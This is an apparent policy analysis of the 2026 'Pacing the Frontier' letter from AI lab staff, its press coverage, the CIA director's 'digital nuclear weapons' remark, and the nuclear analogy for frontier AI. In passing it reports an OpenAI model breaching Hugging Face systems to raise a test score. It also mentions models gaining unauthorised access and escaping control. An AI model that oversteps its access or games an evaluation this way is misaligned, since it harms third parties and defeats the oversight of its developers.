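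They argued that in that case companies, governments and society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers and strengthen oversight. But any company or country that slows down alone expects its competitors to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they cooperated. An AI company might be willing to slow down if it knew its rivals were doing the same, but it currently has no reliable way to check.

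The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on technical tools and oversight systems that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to be able to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

The signatories wanted to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which probably includes the voluntary framework in Trump's order of June 2. They did not ask for an immediate pause, a particular law or limits on any existing model. They did not describe the tools, or say who would decide to use them and when.

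The letter's vagueness helped people with different views to sign it. In the personal comments below the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had the more limited aim of establishing "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", so that people at each company would know people at the others were also worried. Gao and Schulman could both support developing the tools, even if they might later disagree about when to use them.

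### Who signed, and why in July

Many of the signatories held senior positions. They included Dario Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; and Anca Dragan, a Google vice president responsible for AI safety. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left the company. The next day, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

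On the first evening, the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the identities of the anonymous signatories, who made up nearly a quarter of the total. Even so, the named signatories alone show that the worry was common among people who build frontier models.

The timing was due in large part to a security incident in July. An OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman later said on a podcast that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

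An obvious objection to the letter is that Amodei runs Anthropic and could slow it down himself without asking the government. The signatories cited competitive pressure in response. That is a good explanation of why a company would not stop for a year, but a weaker excuse for refusing a short delay, since OpenAI had just paused briefly.

### "Slow", "brake" and "regulate"

The letter asked for a way to slow AI development, but many reporters wrote that it asked for a slowdown. Hadas Gold of CNN began by reporting that top staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development, though the next paragraph quoted the request accurately. Notebookcheck's headline also described a request to slow AI, but its opening sentence corrected this by describing tools for slowing development "if necessary".

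The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* shows that a short headline could be accurate, because the words "a way to" are enough to preserve the letter's meaning.

The Next Web was less careful in its subheading, which says the letter came "days after the same labs championed openness". The labs it had just listed were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic was "notably absent" from that month's open letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. If The Next Web meant the open-weights letter, its charge of inconsistency does not apply to Anthropic. The charge is reasonable to raise about the others, because a company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

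In Spanish, the request also became a demand for regulation. *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden a Trump que regule* (Pérez, 2026), a La Voz de Asturias report that drew on the news agency Europa Press, says the employees asked Trump to regulate AI development. Translation may explain the change. RT en Español's *Más de 1.000 empleados tecnológicos piden frenar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) translated "deliberately pace" as "regular deliberadamente" the pace of development. The Spanish verb *regular* can mean adjusting something, as a thermostat adjusts temperature, or controlling it by law. "Regulating the pace" is a fair translation, but a headline that drops "the pace" appears to be about legislation.

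Diario de Cultura's *Los líderes de la IA piden frenar los modelos más avanzados* (2026), from Argentina, misreported the signatories as wanting help in slowing the *release* of the most advanced models. Slowing releases is closer to what Lutnick had done in June than to anything in the letter. The signatories were worried about AI systems speeding up research inside the companies, which could continue even if no company released another model.

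The least faithful account of the letter appeared six weeks later in the Argentine outlet El Destape. In *La alarmante carta que firmaron más de 1300 empleados de la IA*, Tomjanovich Fourcade (2026) reported that the employees wanted governments to intervene to slow AI's progress. The article's summary presented the letter as a warning about extinction, a word the signatories did not use in their joint statement. Tomjanovich Fourcade also attributed to the signatories a passage in which they argue that no existing method can reliably align AI systems, that is, make them behave as their developers intend. The statement contains no such argument, so the passage may come from a signatory's personal comment or from a different document.

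CNN, Axios, Fortune and Argentina's Diario de Cultura had all covered the letter in its first days, although according to the headline it had gone unnoticed.

### The number of signatories

Reports also give different numbers of signatories, mostly because people kept signing. The earliest dated report of more than 1,300 signatories is Pluralsight's *What's missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* (July 30, 2026). Pluralsight sells technology training and is not a news organisation, but its figure is consistent with the counts reported before and after it.

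| Date | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | 1,134 | The Next Web; akrolsmir |
| July 28–29 | 1,171 | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| July 29 | 1,224 | thezvi |
| About July 30 | More than 1,290 | Notebookcheck |
| July 30 | More than 1,300 | Pluralsight |
| About August 2 | 1,324 | Willison |
| August 6 | 1,350 | RT en Español |

Most of the growth came in the first two days. About 165 people signed between the first evening and July 30, and only about 50 more in the following week. Tomjanovich Fourcade's "more than 1,300" was therefore still correct in September.

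### The nearest thing to a pairing

On July 29, Fortune came close to pairing the letter with Ratcliffe's remark. It placed the letter in a "chaotic and rapidly shifting" period of US policy and mentioned the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as background, without suggesting that they had caused the letter. It also mentioned experts who favour an agreement on AI "akin to nuclear arms control", in which countries would accept limits and check that others kept to them. This analogy was to arms control treaties, which Ratcliffe had not mentioned.

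RT en Español reported Ratcliffe's remark on July 1 but did not mention him in its August 6 article on the letter. As background, that article listed recent cases of AI systems getting out of control, including models that gained unauthorised access to organisations' systems during security tests. RT en Español had presented the speech as a story about war and foreign rivals, so its editors may not have seen the letter and the speech as the same subject.

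In December, Enikos made a similar pairing, using "at the same time" to link Ratcliffe's repeated comparison with the MI6 chief's warning. A reader could easily conclude that the two intelligence chiefs shared a position. They did have some common ground by then. Enikos, citing the Associated Press, reported that Ratcliffe had also spoken about the dangers of AI's *rapid* development, which he had not done in his prepared text in June. But Ratcliffe still concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

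### The case for pairing them

An article could reasonably pair the letter with the June speech. The most concrete link between them is hacking. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the letter that AI agents could now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities, and that without safeguards this could enable cyberattacks "at scale". Officials had feared such attacks in June, and Ratcliffe probably had them in mind when he made his comparison.

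Some signatories also used nuclear images, but to make a different point from Ratcliffe's. Gao likened the moment when AI can build better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Such a reaction is dangerous because it can speed up until nobody can stop it, whoever started it. Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, "like splitting the atom", could bring both immense benefit and immense risk. Ratcliffe, by contrast, explained his comparison in December in terms of the power a weapon gives its owner.

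A better reason to pair the letter with Ratcliffe's speech is that the speech illustrates a problem the signatories described, which is that every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Insurance Journal reported that Ratcliffe had argued the United States must move quickly because its rivals were also pursuing AI. Officials in Beijing could make the same argument about Washington. If every government reasons this way, none will slow down first, even if they all consider the technology dangerous.

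### The case against

Pairing the letter with Ratcliffe's remark is misleading if it suggests that he and the signatories wanted the same thing. The signatories feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and the danger they described would exist even if the United States had no rivals. Ratcliffe was worried about US rivals, and his prepared text does not mention automated AI research.

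The signatories also wanted an international effort and the option of more time. Ratcliffe wanted an American advantage, and in his remarks as delivered, which The Record quoted, he told his audience that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach".

The signatories worked for companies and asked the government to act, while Ratcliffe was a government official asking companies for help, so it is also too simple to say that both appealed to the state. According to his prepared text, Ratcliffe told his listeners at the start that each of them had "a key role in advancing American innovation".

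The hardest claim to defend would be that Ratcliffe's remark prompted the workers' letter. The letter did not mention him or the CIA, and the Hugging Face breach was a more recent and more obvious reason for alarm. Politicians were also concerned about the breach. On August 10 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about companies "losing control" of their technology. His letter (Office of Senator Sanders, 2026) cites the breach near the beginning, along with reports from Anthropic and Meta that their own models had escaped control.

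Still, Ratcliffe and the signatories did not strictly contradict each other, because he wanted the CIA to adopt AI faster and they wanted a way to slow the development of more powerful systems. A government could give its intelligence officers the best existing models while negotiating limits on future ones.

In July, as Willison recounts, Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US". He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. Ratcliffe could have agreed with all of this. Days later Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*. These positions are consistent if he thought the United States should stay ahead and use its lead to negotiate a slower pace. But the two aims conflict in practice, because an American effort to keep its lead gives China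 a reason to distrust any American proposal to slow down.

An article could therefore accurately present the letter and the speech as two views of the same technology, as long as it made clear that the AI workers wanted a way to slow the race and Ratcliffe wanted to win it.

### From the letter to legislation

By September some signatories were going further than the letter. Pachocki wrote on September 6 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei then published an essay calling for slower development, which La Nación's *El CEO de Anthropic pide frenar el ritmo del desarrollo* (2026) reported on September 12. The headlines about a "slowdown" were premature in July but accurately described this essay.

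Two days later, La Nación published *Cómo los empleados dentro de Anthropic y OpenAI vienen alertando* (Isaac, 2026), which credits employees with raising the alarm publicly before their chief executives did. The July letter does not fully fit that account because Amodei also signed it.

The phrase "pacing the frontier" became associated with Amodei. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* uses it to describe his proposals in a review of the year's debate. In November he published a second essay, which proposed the kind of legislation the letter had avoided, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

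Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford compulsory testing more easily than a start-up can. However, the same rules would also let officials stop Anthropic from training its next model, and in June Sacks had attacked Amodei for refusing to withdraw a model.

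## What the remark shows about US national-security thinking

Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of frontier models to digital nuclear weapons but did not explain what the government should do about them. The remark has at least four plausible readings, and each leads to different expectations.

| Reading | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Frontier models are dangerous goods | The government controls who gets them, Americans included |
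| Frontier models are a strategic asset | The government keeps them from rivals and hurries to use them itself |
| The phrase was rhetoric for contractors | Ratcliffe has little use for it in front of other audiences |
| The president's advisers share the view | Several parts of the government act on the same concern |

More than one of these readings can be true. Ratcliffe could have picked a striking phrase for his audience and still been reporting what the advisers thought. UNDEF combined two of the readings in its Spanish introduction, calling AI a strategic asset and adding that Washington was tightening export controls to keep adversaries from stealing or manipulating the models.

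### Dangerous goods

Officials' actions in June are the best evidence that they regarded frontier models as dangerous goods. Lutnick required a licence for foreign access to two models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a third. In both cases officials worried about what the wrong people could do with the models, which is how governments usually think about explosives or dangerous viruses.

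The main reason to doubt that US officials see frontier AI as something like a nuclear weapon is that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on the day Ratcliffe spoke, and Ratcliffe used the speech to argue for faster adoption. Officials who held that view would be unlikely to let a company sell the technology to the public the next day, and the director of the CIA would be even less likely to ask suppliers to deliver more of it, sooner.

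One reply is that a government can restrict foreign access to a technology while speeding up its own use. The United States buys F-35 fighters for its own forces and decides which other countries may have them, and its purchases don't imply that the Pentagon thinks the aircraft is harmless. Ratcliffe was talking about tools for CIA officers. He could want officers to have them quickly and still want to keep them from Chinese or Russian intelligence.

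That reply answers the adoption problem but does not explain the withdrawal, because Lutnick also restored foreigners' access. A defender of the dangerous-goods reading has to argue that the withdrawal was itself an act of control. Lutnick restored access only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models, and he wrote that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5. This resembles a regulator approving a drug after a trial, which does not imply that drugs need no regulation. GPT-5.6 also stayed restricted for another nine days.

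This argument is reasonable, but it weakens the nuclear comparison. No government would approve a nuclear weapon for general sale because its manufacturer had improved the safeguards. The officials who approved Fable 5 must have thought that its safeguards were very good, or that its underlying capabilities were less dangerous than Ratcliffe's phrase suggests.

Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A policy based on danger alone would have covered both, since an American criminal can misuse a hacking tool as easily as a foreign one. The request to OpenAI fits the dangerous-goods reading better because it also kept GPT-5.6 from most American customers. So does the anonymous official's comment to Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own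 systems.

By early December no federal law gave the government general power over the release of frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would go furthest on releases by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. The bills' sponsors wanted to make permanent roughly what Lutnick and the White House had improvised in June, whereas Trump's own order of June 2 had disclaimed mandatory licensing. The dangerous-goods reading therefore describes some officials' behaviour during one month, and the aims of some members of Congress, better than it describes a settled policy.

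### A strategic asset

Ratcliffe talked much more about advantage than about danger. He said the CIA must remain the world's best intelligence agency if the United States was to be "the dominant superpower", and must master new technology "better than our adversaries". The Record quotes him calling AI a domain in which the agency "must excel".

In his opening statement to the Senate in January 2025, Ratcliffe predicted that technologies such as AI and quantum computing would define "the future of national security, geopolitical power, and human civilization". That was 15 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the new models' hacking ability cannot have first persuaded him that AI would decide which countries are powerful.

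The idea also predates the second Trump administration. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, introduced a presidential memorandum on AI and national security in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He listed nuclear weapons among earlier technological leaps, along with electrification, space flight and the internet, but he did so to explain how AI differed from them.

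He gave three differences. AI was developing faster. For example, people had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins by 2018, and four years later Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. Its future was unusually uncertain, because some experts expected exponential progress and others a plateau. And private companies were leading the work, whereas the government had played an early and critical part in developing nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet.

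Anthropic and OpenAI owned their models, which explains much of what happened in June 2026. Officials had to work through export law in one case and a request in the other. If the government had built Fable 5 itself, it could have decided who used the model without a letter from the Commerce Department.

Sullivan's conclusions were similar to Ratcliffe's in several ways. He said that the United States had to use AI in national security faster than its rivals did, and warned that it could have the best team and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He also announced that Biden's memorandum made threats to the American AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority, citing rivals' record of theft and espionage. When Ratcliffe said that adversaries were stealing American technology and that the CIA was helping to stop them, he was describing work that the previous administration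 had already made a high priority.

The two men differed more over caution, though both wanted the government to move quickly. Ratcliffe dismissed the idea of a risk-free approach and offered no plan for finding out whether the systems were safe enough. Sullivan wanted tests of the most advanced systems before their public release, limits on how national-security agencies could use AI, and talks with China about the risks, which American and Chinese officials had begun in Geneva that May. He argued that officials are slow to use systems they do not trust, so such safeguards would speed up adoption, just as safety standards had once allowed trains to run faster.

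Sullivan summed up the policy as "Protect and promote", meaning that the United States should guard its most advanced AI while encouraging other countries to adopt American technology. Unlike the dangerous-goods reading, the strategic-asset reading can therefore explain why Lutnick withdrew the controls. A country that wants to lead the world in AI is set back each week that foreign customers cannot buy its best product, particularly if they can buy a Chinese one instead. Lutnick's department may have reasoned this way, since its spokesman had talked in June about protecting American leadership as well as American security.

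### The quarrel with Anthropic

The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year is harder to fit into this account. The company had refused to lift restrictions that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company's products a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out. Hegseth made the designation in March, and Anthropic went to court to overturn it.

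A government that regarded frontier models as a strategic asset would probably not stop using some of the best ones. The decision is partly excusable because it came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Agencies also did not stay away from the company for long. By late June, some were on Lutnick's list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, and the National Security Agency had been using Anthropic's technology to look for flaws in government systems.

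A better explanation is that officials wanted an asset whose terms of use they could set. In March the Pentagon objected that Anthropic's restrictions were too strict for military work. In June the Commerce Department and its allies objected that the safeguards on Fable 5 were too weak for the public. These complaints are consistent if officials believe that the government, not the company, should decide who may use a powerful model and for what. But the two departments may just have had separate quarrels with Anthropic.

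The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, came close to stating the principle on April 9, in a speech at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technological competition. According to Defense One, he warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit the agency's use of AI, and said the agency wanted several suppliers so it could keep its freedom of action. He did not name Anthropic, but after the events of March the reference was clear.

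Most of Ellis's speech was about the CIA's own work. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, including China's use of advanced AI. Over the next few years, it planned to give analysts AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against professional standards. He said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents and the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

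Ellis said that whoever made the best use of AI models would wield "enormous power". Ratcliffe made nearly the same claim in June about the nation that best harnesses technology. Ellis spoke two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and did not mention the company's programme for sharing it. He described AI as a source of power without comparing it to nuclear weapons, so the CIA was already making that argument before Ratcliffe added the comparison.

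Trump then turned the worry about dependence into policy. Some months after the March designation, according to Insurance Journal, he issued a memorandum calling on defence and national-security agencies to adopt AI quickly from a variety of providers and to seek assurances that nobody would interrupt their access. Bloomberg judged Ratcliffe's June speech to be broadly in line with the memorandum, which is fair on speed and suppliers. It also noted that the memorandum did not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI would require. That was one of the main issues in the dispute over autonomous weapons, and Ratcliffe's promise that people would choose the direction did not settle it either.

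### The December interview

Ratcliffe compared AI to nuclear weapons again at the Reagan forum on December 5. Interfax reported the new statement on December 6, and Enikos reported it on December 7, more than five months after the original speech.

It is less certain whether he used the words "digital nuclear weapons" again. The summary under Enikos's headline suggests he did, but the article quotes the phrase only from June and says he repeated the *comparison*. A recording of the interview would show whether he used the phrase.

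Ratcliffe explained the comparison by pointing to the advantage that nuclear weapons had given the United States, and described a technological race in which the country was still ahead of China. He mentioned both AI's dangers and its potential to help with serious global problems.

At least by December, Ratcliffe's comparison is best read as treating AI as a strategic asset. He was describing a lead that the United States has and could lose. If he had been mainly worried about AI as a dangerous good, he would have said more about who should be allowed to use it.

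Ratcliffe had an opportunity to discuss export controls but did not. *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026), an English-language Associated Press report published by the Georgia radio station WGAU, describes him as "notably reticent and vague" about whether advanced American computer chips had been smuggled into China. He explained that he did not want to give a classified answer in an unclassified setting. That is a normal response from a CIA director, so his reticence is only slight evidence about his views on export controls.

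When asked which rival leader he trusted least, Ratcliffe also said that he trusted none of America's adversaries and verified what they all told him. The question was not about AI, but an official with that attitude is likely to feel safer keeping a lead over China in AI than relying on its promises.

As in June, many news readers would never have learned of the comparison. The Associated Press opened its report with Ukraine and Iran. In Lithuania, BNS's *CŽA vadovas* (2026) followed the Associated Press's account of Putin, Cuba and Iran without mentioning AI. Enikos credits the Associated Press for part of its article, so it probably had a longer version of the report or a separate story.

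Enikos's other source of alarm, a warning by MI6 head Blaise Metreweli, was unrelated to the interview. Newsday's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), an Associated Press story, is timestamped before dawn in California, about 15 hours before the AP's report on Ratcliffe, so Metreweli was not replying to him. Her message also differed from his call for the United States to stay ahead, as she urged the world to prepare for complex cyber disruption.

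### An audience of contractors

The Amazon audience is some evidence that the phrase was mostly rhetoric. Ratcliffe flattered his listeners throughout, telling those from private industry that they were leading "the biggest societal shift in our lifetimes". He wanted them to sell to the CIA and put up with its security rules. The comparison with nuclear weapons made their products sound as important as anything the government has ever bought, and he offered no checkable evidence for it.

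Senior administration officials had become used to describing AI in urgent terms when they wanted their own organisations to act. Bloomberg's reporters thought Ratcliffe sounded like Hegseth, who had announced changes at the Pentagon in January to get AI to the armed forces faster.

But the comparison was an awkward compliment, because governments do not let companies sell nuclear weapons. Anyone in the AI industry who took it seriously would have had reason to fear more orders like the one Anthropic had just received. If Ratcliffe only wanted to please his audience, he had safer ways to do it. The CIA also left the comparison out of its X post about the speech, which would be strange if the agency had meant it as the memorable line.

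Ratcliffe's return to the subject in December is stronger evidence that he believed the comparison. Defence contractors also attend the Reagan forum, so the audience was not completely different, but this time he was answering a television journalist's questions about world affairs and had no purchasing reforms to promote. He also added an explanation he had not given in June. Rhetoric probably explains the vivid phrase and why he used it in a speech to suppliers, but not the belief behind it, which he had been expressing in plainer words since before he took office.

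### The president's advisers

Ratcliffe said the comparison came from his conversations with many of the president's security and economic advisers. Bursa instead took it as reflecting growing concern within the American intelligence services. That concern may be real, but Ratcliffe did not cite his analysts.

The intelligence agencies had published their annual threat assessment three months earlier. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme of the assessment, which covered its use in combat and its importance to economic competitiveness. Ratcliffe testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee that month, alongside the heads of other agencies. The assessment came out before Mythos Preview was announced, so official concern about AI did not depend on that model. The assessment's attention to economics also makes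 it less surprising that Ratcliffe talked to economic advisers, among others.

The government's actions in June suggest that officials in several agencies were worried about frontier AI at once. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy approached OpenAI, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was testing what Anthropic's technology could do. Ratcliffe's claim that such officials had been discussing frontier models in grave terms is therefore easy to believe.

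Ratcliffe's statement is good evidence that officials shared a worry, but the events of June suggest that they had not agreed on a plan. Commerce sent its June 12 letter without interagency review, only ten days after Trump had signed an order built on voluntary cooperation. None of the reports of the speech quotes another adviser using the nuclear comparison.

In October, Trump's White House put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of its AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The director oversees all the US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, and Ratcliffe held the post in Trump's first term. The appointment suggests that the White House had come to treat AI as primarily a security matter.

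Trump may simply have chosen Clayton for his experience as a financial regulator. Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, in Trump's first term, and DiMolfetta describes the new role as leading discussions of *domestic* technology and economic policy, which is not the usual work of an intelligence chief. In either case, one official was now responsible for both the security and the economic side of AI, the two subjects that Ratcliffe said the president's advisers had been discussing in June.

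It is harder to know whether the nuclear comparison changed any decision. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a commentary for the defence website War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Ratcliffe's public remark cannot have influenced the June decisions, because Lutnick's order came 18 days before it and the request to OpenAI also came first. The private conversations could have influenced them, but Ratcliffe did not say when those conversations began. Neither Lutnick, in his letters, nor the officials who explained the letters to reporters are known to have mentioned nuclear weapons.

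## How far frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons

The comparison was familiar long before Ratcliffe used it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounted that Elon Musk had rated the risk from AI "significantly higher" than that from nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. By September 2026, Gibbons thought the nuclear analogy had prevailed over at least fifty others.

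Searches found no AI or nuclear weapons specialist who had responded directly to Ratcliffe's phrase, but many have written about the wider analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field.

The most detailed case for the comparison is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because it too can strengthen a country and cause mass destruction. They want nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get dangerous capabilities.

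Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Digital nuclear weapons" can mean that AI can do comparable harm, that it gives a country comparable power, or that governments should control it in a comparable way. Any of these claims could be true without the others, but Bursa moved from the first to the third without distinguishing them.

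An engineered virus might kill as many people as a nuclear attack, but it would give a government little power, because the government could not aim it or keep it from infecting its own citizens. Electrification, by contrast, made countries much stronger without being a weapon.

A technology's power or capacity for harm does not determine how governments should control it. Electricity is powerful, but nobody tried to restrict it to a few countries. Biological and nuclear weapons can both cause great harm, but treaties control them differently. The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans them for everyone but provides no inspectors, while the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed countries and requires inspections in the others.

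Governments also impose strict controls for other reasons. International treaties regulate the trade in narcotic drugs, which give no country power over its rivals. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer under an arms-export law for releasing such software. Encryption later became the basis of online banking.

Evidence that the Mythos models are dangerous is therefore not enough to justify Lutnick's June order, and the order does not show that the models are as dangerous as a nuclear bomb.

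The table sets out seven properties that bear on these claims.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier models | Policy if the likeness held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | One bomb can destroy a city in seconds | The worst cases are still forecasts | Decide before release who may have each model |
| Scarcity of inputs | A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | Training needs advanced chips, but fewer over time for the same ability | License and track the chips |
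| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | A copy costs almost nothing | Guard a small number of sites |
| Civilian use | Reactors normally use much weaker fuel than bombs | The same model serves programmers and hackers | Share the civilian version and inspect its users |
| Attribution | Few countries could be responsible | Attackers are numerous and can hide | Threaten to punish the attacker |
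| Deterrence | Each side can retaliate after an attack | The main proposal relies on sabotage beforehand | Make sure both sides stay vulnerable |
| Verification | Inspectors can count and measure material | Computing for different purposes can look alike | Sign treaties that provide for inspections |

### Scale of harm

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people by the end of 1945, and many modern warheads are far more powerful. No cyberattack has killed close to that many people. The best evidence on frontier models' hacking ability in 2026 comes from tests and from defenders who used the Mythos models to examine their own software.

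Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on June 11, 2026, separates two skills that an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in a program, and the other is writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. People who had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were partly relying on an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests that were too easy to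 reveal a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that were not real. Other users had reported few false alarms, however, and partly for that reason Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

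Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a "step up" over earlier models and significant improvement in multi-stage attacks. But, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT, the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

These results show a worrying advance, but a smaller one than the atomic bomb was over conventional bombs. The Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of its day. A model seven months ahead of the trend did in April what people would have expected in November.

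Hacking could still kill people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe attackers switching digital thermostats on and off until power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Most deaths would probably come later, from a lack of heating, clean water or medical care. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, likewise compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, and calls the analogy with a sudden attack misleadingly simple.

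Biological weapons are a more plausible route to deaths on a nuclear scale, although Ratcliffe's remarks point to hacking. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that some AI systems without safeguards already did better than experts on many virology tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can restrict those whether or not AI is involved.

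One can take the danger seriously without comparing it to nuclear weapons. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urges governments to treat Mythos as a national security risk that needs urgent action, and the evidence supports going that far.

### Stolen uranium and stolen weights

Thieves might steal highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb. To steal a frontier model, they would take its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file fits on a one-terabyte portable drive.

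The uranium's owner now has less of it, and a stocktake will show the loss. If the police recover all the stolen uranium, the danger is over. If the thieves build a bomb and set it off, they must steal more uranium to build another.

The AI company still has its weights and may not notice the theft. Recovering the drive would not help much, since the thieves could have made copies. They could also remove the model's safeguards. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June is a separate system, so the thieves could run the model without it.

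But the thieves would need computing power to use the weights. To run quickly, a model this size has to fit in the memory of specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so they would need at least 13 chips. A criminal gang could rent that many. Running 10,000 AI researchers around the clock, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, would probably take thousands, even though one set of chips can serve several users at once.

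Thieves could therefore use stolen weights to do harm more easily than to gain power. A gang with a few chips could attack hospitals, but only a country or company with large data centres could use the same weights to transform an economy or armed forces. A stolen nuclear bomb, by contrast, is equally destructive whether a small group or a large country uses it.

This difference also affects whom to guard against. Ratcliffe spoke of adversaries stealing American technology. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping weights safe from a rival superpower is implausible, since it would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They want security good enough to stop terrorists, and think publishing the weights of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse, because the model would be "irreversibly proliferated".

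To keep terrorists from running such models, they would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed at their licensed locations. The chips could also report their location and stop working without regular authorisation. The comparison has some force because only a few companies can make these chips and a model's performance depends heavily on the computing power put into it.

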